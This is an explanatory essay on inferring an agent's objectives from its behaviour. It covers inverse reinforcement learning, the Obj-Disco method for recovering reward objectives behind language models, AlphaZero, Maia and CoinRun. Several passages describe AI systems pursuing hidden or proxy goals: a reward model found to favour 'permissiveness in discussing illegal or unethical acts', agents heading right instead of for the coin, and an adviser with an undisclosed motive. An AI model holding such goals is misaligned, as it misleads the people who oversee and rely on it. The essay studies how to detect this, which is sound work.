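A record of an agent's behaviour is enough to copy it, but economists want the reward function because it may predict what people will do when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied so little that past behaviour can't show directly what a cut would do, so economists estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and simulated their choices under other taxes. Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate from 110 million trips how travellers weigh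 time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Real agents seldom do the same thing every time. Many researchers therefore assume that choices are softly optimal, which means that better actions are likelier but not certain. If Q(s, a) is the total the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual, the probability that it takes a is proportional to

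e^(Q(s, a)/λ)

where λ measures how random its choices are. Economists usually assume instead that people always choose what is best for them but care about details the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, for a standard distribution of those unseen details, the two assumptions give the same probabilities.

An observer can learn more from a softly optimal agent than from a perfect one. A zero reward is consistent with anything a perfect agent does, but a softly optimal agent with that reward would take every action equally often. If the observer knows λ, it can also infer from the action frequencies how much better one action is than another, not just which is best.

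This is still not enough to identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that watching a softly optimal agent in one environment fixes its reward function only up to a change called potential shaping. Take any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. The agent will behave in exactly the same way if we replace its reward with

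r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − δ × E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E denotes an average over the states that might follow. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had studied such changes for a different purpose, to find out which extra rewards a programmer could add without changing the best policy.

Behaviour stays the same because the extra terms along any path add up to Φ(s₀). The first step adds Φ(s₀) − δΦ(s₁), the second adds δΦ(s₁) − δ²Φ(s₂), and so on, so everything except Φ(s₀) cancels. Every plan that starts in the same state therefore gains the same amount, and the agent has no reason to choose a different plan.

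For example, a robot starts each run beside a fresh spill. It can mop, which leaves the floor clean, or wait, which leaves a stain. Either way, the floor then stays as it is. The three states are the spill, the clean floor and the stained floor. Let δ be 0.5 and λ be 1, and consider two possible reward functions.

| Reward for | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping the spill | 0 | 2 |
| Waiting beside the spill | 0 | 0 |
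| Each step with a clean floor | 2 | 0 |
| Each step with a stained floor | 0 | 0 |

A robot with reward A values clean floors, and one with reward B values mopping. Mopping is worth 2 under both rewards. Under A, this is the sum 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …), and under B it comes all at once. Waiting is worth nothing under either, so both robots mop with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The two rewards differ by a potential of −4 for the clean floor and 0 for the other states. We could not determine which reward a robot has from any number of runs beside this spill.

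Counting gives the size of the ambiguity. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the k actions in a state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, which are the values of Φ at each state.

Economists often deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every state, for instance by assuming that doing nothing is always worth 0. A well-known study of when to replace bus engines fixed the reward of replacing the engine. Kang shows that the policy then determines all the other rewards, and describes the assumption as a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The mopping robot illustrates their concern. If we assume that doing nothing is worth 0 in every state, including beside a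 clean floor, the calculation returns reward B, which fits the robot's behaviour perfectly even if the robot really has reward A.

### Changing the environment

The two rewards make different predictions if the mop is dry, so that mopping leaves a stain just as waiting does. A robot with reward A would then be indifferent and mop half the time, while one with reward B would still mop 88% of the time. If the robot mopped 73% of the time, it would have a mixture of the two motives, with a reward of 1 for mopping and 1 for each step with a clean floor. (This takes for granted that waiting and stains are worth nothing to it.)

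Changing the robot's patience can also distinguish the two rewards. With δ at 0.75, clean floors from the next step onward are worth 6 to a robot with reward A, so it mops 99.8% of the time. A robot with reward B still mops 88% of the time, because its reward comes immediately.

Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's policies in two environments, or under two discount factors, are typically enough to determine its reward up to an added constant, which never affects a choice. This works if the reward is the same in both cases and the agent's actions affect what happens next in sufficiently different ways. The observer also has to know λ, because an agent with rewards twice as large and choices twice as random would behave identically.

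Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate superficial ambiguity, such as a constant added to the reward, from ambiguity that remains only because the observer hasn't seen the agent in the right situations. They show that an observer who can choose the environments can remove the second kind to any desired precision. The number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the number of states.

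More data from the same environment helps in a different way, by making the estimates more precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This error counts only differences that affect behaviour. Ten times as many runs beside the same spill would give a much better estimate of the 88%, but would not help to choose between A and B.

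Some predictions don't require that choice. If the owner added a reward of 1 for waiting, mopping would be better by 1 instead of 2, and the robot would mop 73% of the time whichever reward it had. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of such predictions exist. An observer therefore doesn't always need to know an agent's exact goal, but he has to check whether his prediction depends on it.

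### When the reasoning is unknown too

All these results assume that the agent is rational apart from some randomness, but people make systematic mistakes. Suppose the 70-year-old man agrees to drink less and then drinks as much as before. He may value drink more than his health, or he may value his health more and lack self-control.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine this problem in general. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For instance, if a woman takes her blood pressure tablets every morning, several combinations of reward function and planner fit what she does.

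| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses what serves the reward best | Values good health |
| Chooses what serves the reward worst | Values bad health |
| Looks only at the immediate reward | Values taking tablets, whatever follows |
| Ignores the reward and always takes tablets | Values nothing |

Behaviour reveals nothing about an agent's reward function without some assumption about its planner, because for any reward function there is a planner that would produce the same behaviour, even if that planner ignores the reward. An AI that tried to serve a person by maximising its best guess at her reward could not rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

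Observing the agent in new environments solved the robot problem but can't solve this one. A perfectly rational agent with goal R picks the action with the highest expected R. A perfectly anti-rational agent with goal minus R picks the action with the lowest expected minus R, which is the same action, so the two agents behave identically in every environment.

Preferring the simplest explanation barely helps to distinguish a rational agent with goal R from the anti-rational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs to a program for the rational agent produces a program for the anti-rational one, so the two are almost equally simple.

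The bottom two combinations in the table do even better, because they contain little beyond the information needed to generate the behaviour, which any explanation must include. A realistic account of a person would be longer because it would also have to specify each of her biases and its size. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from examples that a realistic account would be longer and call this a conjecture, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it. That argument requires only a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the preferred explanation was very short.

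An observer who only wants to predict the woman's behaviour can safely ignore the anti-rational explanation, because it makes the same predictions. But the explanation matters to anyone who wants to help her, since it implies that she would be better off ill. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with helping. They wanted to know whether an AI could learn what people value by watching them, so that it could act on those values better than they do.

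One reply is to make assumptions about how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend this, and call the assumptions "normative" because observation alone can't justify them. Assuming that the woman gets what she wants more often than chance would is enough to exclude the anti-rational explanation. Deciding what the drinker wants requires a more specific assumption. If we assume that his mistakes are random, we will conclude from years of steady drinking that he prefers to drink. Other researchers have instead modelled particular biases, such as excessive impatience, and estimated them together with preferences. Another approach starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data.

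People seem to manage with assumptions like these. They often agree about what someone wants and when he is acting against his own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. This agreement makes the problem look less hopeless in practice, but it does not show that the shared assumptions are correct, and it gives little reason to apply them to a reasoner very different from a person.

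Another reply is that the observer could look for evidence beyond the choices, for example by asking the drinker what he wants. But his answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to make an assumption about his honesty and self-knowledge to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

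With an AI system, researchers can also examine the program. If it scores its options and takes the one with the highest score, the score is a natural candidate for its reward. That reading would rule out a planner that ignores its reward, because changing the scores would change the action. The sign of the reward is still partly a matter of labelling, since a program that picks the lowest score could be avoiding losses or failing to obtain rewards.

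### Belief or desire?

An unusual act can reflect either an unusual goal or an unusual belief, so the dry mop test works only if the robot knows that the mop is dry. If it doesn't, a robot that values clean floors will keep mopping, and an observer may conclude that it values mopping itself.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss an example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis got what he wanted, but he did not intend to do it that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Someone who knew only his desire and the result would get his reasons wrong.

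Ward and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. Roughly, the agent intended it if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also led to the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

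The doctor could try this on the AI adviser that might be trying to fill places on the training course by telling it that the course will be full whether or not her patient enrols. If it then stops recommending the course, that would suggest that filling places was one of its reasons. If it has several reasons, removing one might not change its recommendation, so she would have to remove them together. The adviser also has to believe her. Ward and colleagues prove that a version of the test based only on behaviour agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs. Their proof assumes that the agent does as well as possible in every changed environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

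An observer who knows what an agent wants can use its behaviour to learn what it believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wanted only to win the game. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could use where the players served to infer how they thought each kind of serve affected their chances. Most studies instead assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions, and infer what they want. If both beliefs and desires are unknown, different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

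In the simple example of a diagnosis threshold, treating a missed case of pneumonia as three times as bad has the same effect on a doctor's diagnosis as tripling the odds of pneumonia. An adviser that seems to put unusual weight on not missing the disease may instead estimate that it is more common.

A related problem is state-dependent utility, where the worth of a prize depends on the state of the world. Suppose a market trader prefers a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £100 if it doesn't. She may still think rain is less likely than not, because she sells little on wet days and £100 may be worth three times as much to her then. If her credence in rain is 40%, the first ticket is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to her and the second 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. She would choose the same tickets as an office worker who thinks the chance of rain is two thirds and values £100 equally in any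 weather.

Watching how the trader and the office worker respond to evidence doesn't help tell them apart. If a new forecast halves the odds of rain, both become indifferent between the two tickets. In the formula for expected utility, only the product of a state's probability and the utility of the prize in that state affects the choice, so multiplying the probability by any positive number and dividing the utility by the same number leaves the choice unchanged. (If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, dividing them all by their total changes nothing.) To distinguish the two people, an observer has to assume that money is worth the same to them in every state, that their credences are accurate, or that they will report their credences honestly.

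### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Even a known objective and a complete record of behaviour may not be enough to predict what an agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who can see how much utility each decision produces. The observer knows that the agent always maximises expected utility and is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. But the observer doesn't know the agent's world model, which matters once the environment changes.

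In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often each one works in patients with good and poor blood pressure, as the first two rows of the table show. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure.

| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally good blood pressure (40% of patients) | 50% | 100% |
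| Naturally poor blood pressure (60% of patients) | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by one world model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by another world model | 80% | 40% |

The observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though treatment 2 worked for everyone with good blood pressure. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally poor may differ in other ways, such as fitness, and the record doesn't show how they would respond to either treatment once a drug had corrected it. On the first world model, none of them would do well with treatment 1, and two thirds would do well with treatment 2. On the second, all of them would do well with treatment 1 and none with treatment 2. Both models fit everything the AI has seen and done.

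The record can still narrow the possibilities. In this case, the AI must believe that treatment 2's advantage on the second drug is between −40 and +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. Roughly, ruling one out is easier when the new condition was already common in the old environment. Suppose 80% of patients had naturally good blood pressure, with the same success rates. Treatment 2 would then work for at least 80% of patients on the second drug. Treatment 1 would work for at most 60%, which is half of the 80% plus all of the remaining 20%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 2. With these success rates, he can be sure whenever more than two thirds of patients had naturally good blood pressure.

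Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. No method could overcome these limits using only a record of behaviour, however much data it contained. The doctor is usually worse off than their observer, because she doesn't know the adviser's objective either. But she can ask the adviser what it expects to happen in the new conditions, and researchers may be able to examine its world model directly.

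### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Researchers can test a recovery method on language models by training a model on a known reward and checking whether the method finds it. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) did this in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* with a method called Obj-Disco. It takes a reward signal, usually the scores that a separate network gives to a language model's replies during training, and breaks it into a short list of weighted objectives in plain English.

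Obj-Disco uses copies of the model saved at different points in training. A second language model compares their replies to the same prompts and proposes objectives that might explain how the replies changed. It concentrates on the prompts where the current list of objectives predicts the reward worst. Obj-Disco provisionally selects the proposal that most improves the prediction. Other language models then check that the objective's description is clear enough to score replies by, and Obj-Disco checks that those scores follow a steady trend during training. If the objective passes both checks, Obj-Disco adds it to the list and repeats the process.

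In the controlled tests, the researchers built the reward from three objectives they chose themselves. They then trained a new model on the objectives that Obj-Disco had found and scored its replies with the original reward. The new model consistently scored more than 90% as high as a model trained on the original reward. Results were similar for several publicly available reward models. The language models were small by current standards, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

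This 90% is a ratio of scores, not the proportion of objectives that the method identified correctly. As in the mopping robot example, a different reward can lead to equally good behaviour. The ratio also isn't adjusted for what the model would have scored before training.

The studies with people gave more modest results. Participants saw a reply from the original model and chose the most similar of four others. They chose the reply from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method and 20.6% for a model without the extra training. In another study, participants read example replies and tried to identify which of four objectives the replies illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

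Obj-Disco may be most useful for finding objectives that nobody thought to look for. Chen and colleagues applied it to a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, the objectives it found included more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer replies (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). Across 34 runs, Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, so a single run would miss the problem about four times in ten. A method that chose from 15 objectives written in advance found one 44.1% of the time, and asking a language model to suggest objectives from a sample of replies never did.

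This is much easier than inferring an objective from conclusions. Obj-Disco needs the reward scores and the saved copies, which a doctor using a commercial adviser would not have. When the researchers gave it only the first and last copies, it found the misaligned behaviour in one of four runs, down from three of four. Obj-Disco also describes the reward used in training, which may differ from what the trained system pursues, as the CoinRun agent showed.

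## What game-playing systems show

Observers know a chess program's objective without inferring it, because its makers chose it and the rules of chess define it. Researchers can therefore keep the objective fixed and see how often programs and people reach the same conclusions, or change it and see which moves change.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and score points for surrounding territory and capturing stones. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. According to the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, it had learned partly from 30 million moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without seeing any human games. It started by playing at random and improved by playing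 against itself.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, which is the expected result of the game. AlphaGo used two separate networks, a policy network for the moves and a value network for the result.

AlphaZero then looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many lines of play. Each trial starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest

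Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value from earlier trials that included this move, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of earlier trials that passed through the position, n is the number that continued with this move, and c sets how much the search explores. The search therefore gives more trials to a move with a high P but few trials so far. When a trial reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the averages for all the moves that led there. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 trials before each move and, after the opening, played the move with the most trials.

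Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its value estimates closer to the actual game results. The objective enters training through those results, which record only a win, a draw or a loss.

The search maximises the network's estimate of the result rather than the result itself. The post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* raises the possibility that, when the value network overrates a lost position, the search would prefer moves that preserve the network's error over moves that improve the real chance of winning.

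When AlphaZero plays a grandmaster's move, nobody learns what its makers trained it to do, because they already knew. What these programs can help to estimate is P(agree | shared), the probability that a reasoner with the same aim reaches the same conclusion. The doctor's calculation simply assumed that it was 90%. (A program and a grandmaster have the same kind of goal rather than a shared one, since each wants to win for itself, but that is enough to make them look for the same moves.)

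### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero can't have copied people, so any resemblance to human thinking must have another source. McGrath and colleagues looked for this resemblance inside the network. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For more complex ones, such as king safety and mobility, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose evaluation rules came from human experts. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins.

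The network has 20 main layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. For each layer and concept, the researchers fitted a simple linear formula that predicted the concept from a small share of those numbers, then tested it on 30,000 new positions from human games. They kept the formula simple so that it could succeed only if the network had already done most of the computation. For comparison, they tried to predict the concepts directly from the board, and to use the network's layers to predict random numbers.

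By step 64,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, up from almost none early in training. The researchers could also predict from the network whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. When they predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations of positions from the numbers of pieces on each side, the weight on each kind of piece settled close to the value chess players commonly give it.

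The match was incomplete because some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to predict. McGrath and colleagues also stress that they found only correlations, so AlphaZero may use some other feature that usually accompanies the human concept.

Most of these concepts would be useful for other objectives too. A program designed to lose as quickly as possible would also have to recognise when a queen was open to capture. The weights on the pieces are better evidence about the objective, since such a program would presumably put a negative weight on its own queen. Similarly, the two AIXI advisers shared a world model but made opposite plans.

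Different training runs of AlphaZero also produced different preferred moves. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times, changing only the random starting point, and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave 93% and 89% probability to moving a knight, the reply known as the Berlin defence. The other two gave 89% and 86% to moving a pawn on the edge of the board. The two replies are about equally good in theory. An observer who inferred different objectives from different preferred replies would be wrong about four of the six pairs of networks.

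AlphaZero also arrived at these openings differently from human players. Before 1800, White began nearly all recorded games by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and top players' first moves have become more varied since. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Human players long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse than the pawn move, but the networks that came to prefer the Berlin did so soon after mastering the basics.

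### Concepts that grandmasters lacked

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023 preprint, later published in PNAS), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have, which a search for human concepts would miss. They used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions, then searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished its choices there. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another network and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games.

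Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new ones. All four improved, though the sample is too small to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that part of the gap between AlphaZero and the best human players came from knowledge that people could learn without any change in what they wanted.

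Schut and colleagues suggest that different motivations and objectives may explain some of the gap, because AlphaZero's training rewards accurate evaluation of the position. A grandmaster may instead choose a slightly inferior move to confuse a tired opponent. But the grandmaster still wants to win. AlphaZero has trained only against opponents as good as itself, so the apparent difference in objectives may be a difference in beliefs about the opponent.

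### Winning against winning by more

A game of Go ends with a score, so a program's objective can be changed slightly. One program might maximise its chance of winning and another its expected margin. Suppose move A is certain to win by half a point, while move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses by 5. The first program would choose A, and the second would choose B because its expected margin is 17.5 points.

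| | Chance of winning | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 100% | 0.5 points |
| Move B | 90% | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5 points |

The win-maximiser plays A and the margin-maximiser plays B, even though they make the same predictions about what might follow each move. Someone who assumed good players want as many points as possible would think the win-maximiser had mistakenly given up 17 points.

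Nature, in a passage quoted by Chalkdust, described AlphaGo as seeming to hold back its power, because it sometimes gave up material to make a win more likely. Human players tend to go for territory. At the end of a game, when every remaining move wins, all moves are equally good for a program that maximizes only its chance of winning, so it may give away points without gaining anything.

Programs with these two objectives also handle risk differently. Suppose a program can play quietly or wildly, with the same expected margin either way. The final margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points if it plays quietly and 12 if it plays wildly.

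| Expected margin | Chance of winning with quiet play | Chance of winning with wild play |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points ahead | 93% | 69% |
| 6 points behind | 7% | 31% |

An agent that maximises its expected margin is indifferent between safe and risky moves with the same expected margin, whether it is ahead or behind. An agent that maximises its chance of winning plays safely when ahead and takes risks when behind. Pasqualini and colleagues derive this pattern in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022). An observer who saw the second agent play only when behind might think it liked risk for its own sake.

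With perfect play, this difference would disappear. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so a player who could calculate every line to the end would face no uncertainty. If any move led to a win, the move with the largest margin would also win. A perfect margin-maximiser would therefore never lose a game that a perfect win-maximiser would have won, and only the size of the wins could distinguish them. Real programs can't calculate that far, so they have to treat an unclear position much like a gamble. Similarly, perfect evidence would have hidden the different thresholds of the doctors who read X-rays.

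The choice of objective also affects how well a program learns. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successors to predict the score difference instead of the winner, using a small 9×9 board and 1.4 million games of self-play. The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, several of them from clearly better positions. In balanced positions, it often lost by trying to extend its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win. The researchers suggest that training on the score may have directly caused this.

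Designers can also make a program pursue points by less direct means. The same team had already built SAI, and *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program played 9×9 Go at a superhuman level and could target high scores. SAI learned only from wins and losses, but it estimated how its chance of winning would change if one side received bonus points. The number of bonus points that would make the game even is an estimate of the margin. KataGo, another strong program, maximises a mixture of the chance of winning and a function of the score.

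*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out that AlphaZero's users must explicitly balance winning against the margin of victory if they care about both, and offers a version that needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes. On a sample game, this version learned optimal play about as quickly as AlphaZero. A ranking is enough for a perfect player in a game without chance, but it was not enough for the walkers deciding whether to take an umbrella, who ranked the outcomes the same way and still acted differently.

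A program can win more often by maximizing something other than wins. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) reports an experiment with Carcassonne, a board game in which players draw landscape tiles and place them for points. Two versions of tree search played each other. One received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the other received the score difference. The version rewarded for score difference won 48 of 50 games when it moved second and 45 of 50 when it moved first. Each version had only 400 trials per search, and the score difference probably provides more information per trial than a win or loss alone.

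An observer of these matches who assumed that the program better at winning was the one trained to win would have picked the wrong program. Similarly, the X-ray network trained without the hospital's costs served the hospital better than the one trained with them. No general rule would let the observer correct for this, because in Go the score-trained program was the weaker one.

### Predicting people instead of beating them

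In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) changed the objective more drastically. Their chess program, Maia, has much the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but they trained it to predict the next move in games between people on Lichess, a free chess site. They did not reward it for winning, and they removed the search. They trained nine versions, each on players within a narrow range of skill, and tested them on about 500,000 positions per range, leaving out opening moves and moves by players who were almost out of time.

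Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Both engines play to win, as most of the human players presumably did.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether skill explained this, since the engines are far stronger than almost anyone on Lichess. They compared 15 versions of Stockfish that looked different numbers of moves ahead. Weakening the engine did not make its moves more human, and the strongest version was the best at predicting even fairly weak players. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on.

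Later programs have improved on Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The earlier systems included Allie (*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024), which learns from sequences of moves much as a language model learns from sequences of words.

| System | Human moves predicted correctly |
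|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

No model can predict human moves perfectly, because people of the same strength play different moves in the same position. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human chess moves and notes that KataGo has a network that predicts human moves in Go.

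Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 was not designed by OpenAI to play chess, but it still predicted people's moves better than the original Maia. It had an advantage because its input included the earlier moves of the game, which Maia and Maia-2 were not given in this comparison.

Maia reproduces people's habits as well as their good moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired it with Leela in games against Stockfish and examined the positions where Maia and Leela recommended different moves. Maia's choices showed most of the human biases the researchers looked for. For example, Maia was less likely than Leela to choose a move that started and ended on the flanks, the three columns on each side of the board. The exception was people's reluctance to retreat, which Maia showed no more than Leela did.

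All this can make agreement count against a shared aim. Suppose an unknown program either plays to win and matches people's moves 40% of the time (a figure chosen for illustration) or imitates them and matches 57% of the time. If it matches 57 moves out of 100, and we treat the moves as independent, the odds in favour of imitation rise by a factor of

(0.57/0.40)⁵⁷ × (0.43/0.60)⁴³ ≈ 350

So the program that agrees with people more often is almost certainly the one that wasn't trained to pursue their goal of winning. A more efficient test would use positions where most people make a mistake, because an engine should find the right move and an imitator should repeat the mistake.

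The network's design would not reveal its objective, because the same architecture produced both the best imitator of ordinary players and an engine that no human could beat, depending on the games it learned from. Monroe and colleagues trained this kind of network on games that Leela had played against itself. The new network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, enough to score about 64% against the older version, and with it Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

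### After the coin moved

Maia's makers knew that they were not training it to win. In CoinRun, the makers rewarded the agent for what they wanted, which was reaching the coin, but it learned something else. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to test whether agents could cope with unseen levels. The levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the far right. An observer could therefore have watched the agent succeed on any number of new levels without learning whether it was after the coin or just heading right. As with the mopping robot, she needed to see a different kind of situation, such as a level with the coin somewhere else.

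Even after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, success could be misleading, because an agent that runs to the end of a level will hit some coins on the way. They therefore worked out how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. In a similar comparison in *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The follow-up suggests that the 3.63-point difference may have come from the ordinary agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. That agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept running after passing it.

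It is also hard to say whether the agent was pursuing the wall at the end of the level instead of the coin, or simply heading right. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured the second explanation. However, the agent's critic, which predicted its reward, had come to associate reward with a place, while its actor, which chose its moves, had learned a direction. The objective someone inferred would therefore have depended on which part of the agent they examined.

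In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so we can't call choosing the gem a mistake without knowing which one the researchers intended.

In a third game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay reduced its reward. It had learned to treat collecting keys as an end rather than a means. An observer who saw only the training levels would have had no reason to suspect this, because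 an agent that wanted only to open chests would also have gathered every key.

More varied training often fixes the problem, but the amount of variety needed differs between games. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner in which the cheese could appear. The agent did better as the corner grew, but it kept relying on location until the corner was quite large.

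The 2023 follow-up tested a method that does not require rewards in the new situations. Its agent first trained on the usual levels, then kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had moved. Unlike the ordinary agent, it learned to go for the coin. Two goals that had always coincided in training no longer did in the new levels, although nothing there showed which one the agent's makers had intended.

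## Whether the evidence from games carries over to open-ended reasoning

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, yet it came to value the pieces much as people do and to recognise many of the same threats. It is tempting to expect something similar of an AI adviser, by an analogy like this:

1. In chess and Go, programs that play to win reach many of the conclusions of people who play to win.
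2. An AI adviser reaches many of the conclusions of people who try to help a patient, a client or a country.
3. So the adviser is probably trying to help too.

Researchers knew AlphaZero's objective and observed how much it agreed with people. The analogy requires the reverse, inferring an objective from agreement, and that also depends on how often systems with *other* objectives agree with people. The evidence from chess is discouraging for this inference, because Maia, which does not play to win, matches people's moves better than engines that do.

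The analogy also depends on how much other fields resemble games, which varies widely. In chess and Go, everyone knows the objective, the rules fix the options, and the final result settles who was right. Programs can practise and search enough to come near the best play, and researchers can set up cases that distinguish one possible objective from another, as they did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

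| Field | Agreed objective | Fixed options | Result that settles the matter | Near the best play | Telling cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | For a given theorem | For the steps of a proof | For correctness | In places | Easy to set up |
| Programming | As far as the client specified it | Partly | For whatever the tests cover | Often | Easy to set up |
| Forecasting | If there is a scoring rule | Usually | Yes, but late | Seldom | Mostly imagined |
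| Policy advice | Disputed | No | Seldom | No | Mostly imagined |
| Ethics | Disputed | No | No | Hard to say | Mostly imagined |

### What other fields lack

Two economists may agree that a tax would raise £2 billion and cost 10,000 jobs, and still disagree on whether to introduce it. No rulebook defines winning for them. A programmer has a specification, but it won't list everything the client would object to, such as deleting old customer records to make a page load faster. A scoring rule can define a forecaster's objective, though economists had to estimate professional forecasters' loss functions because nobody had written them down. In ethics, part of the question is what to aim at.

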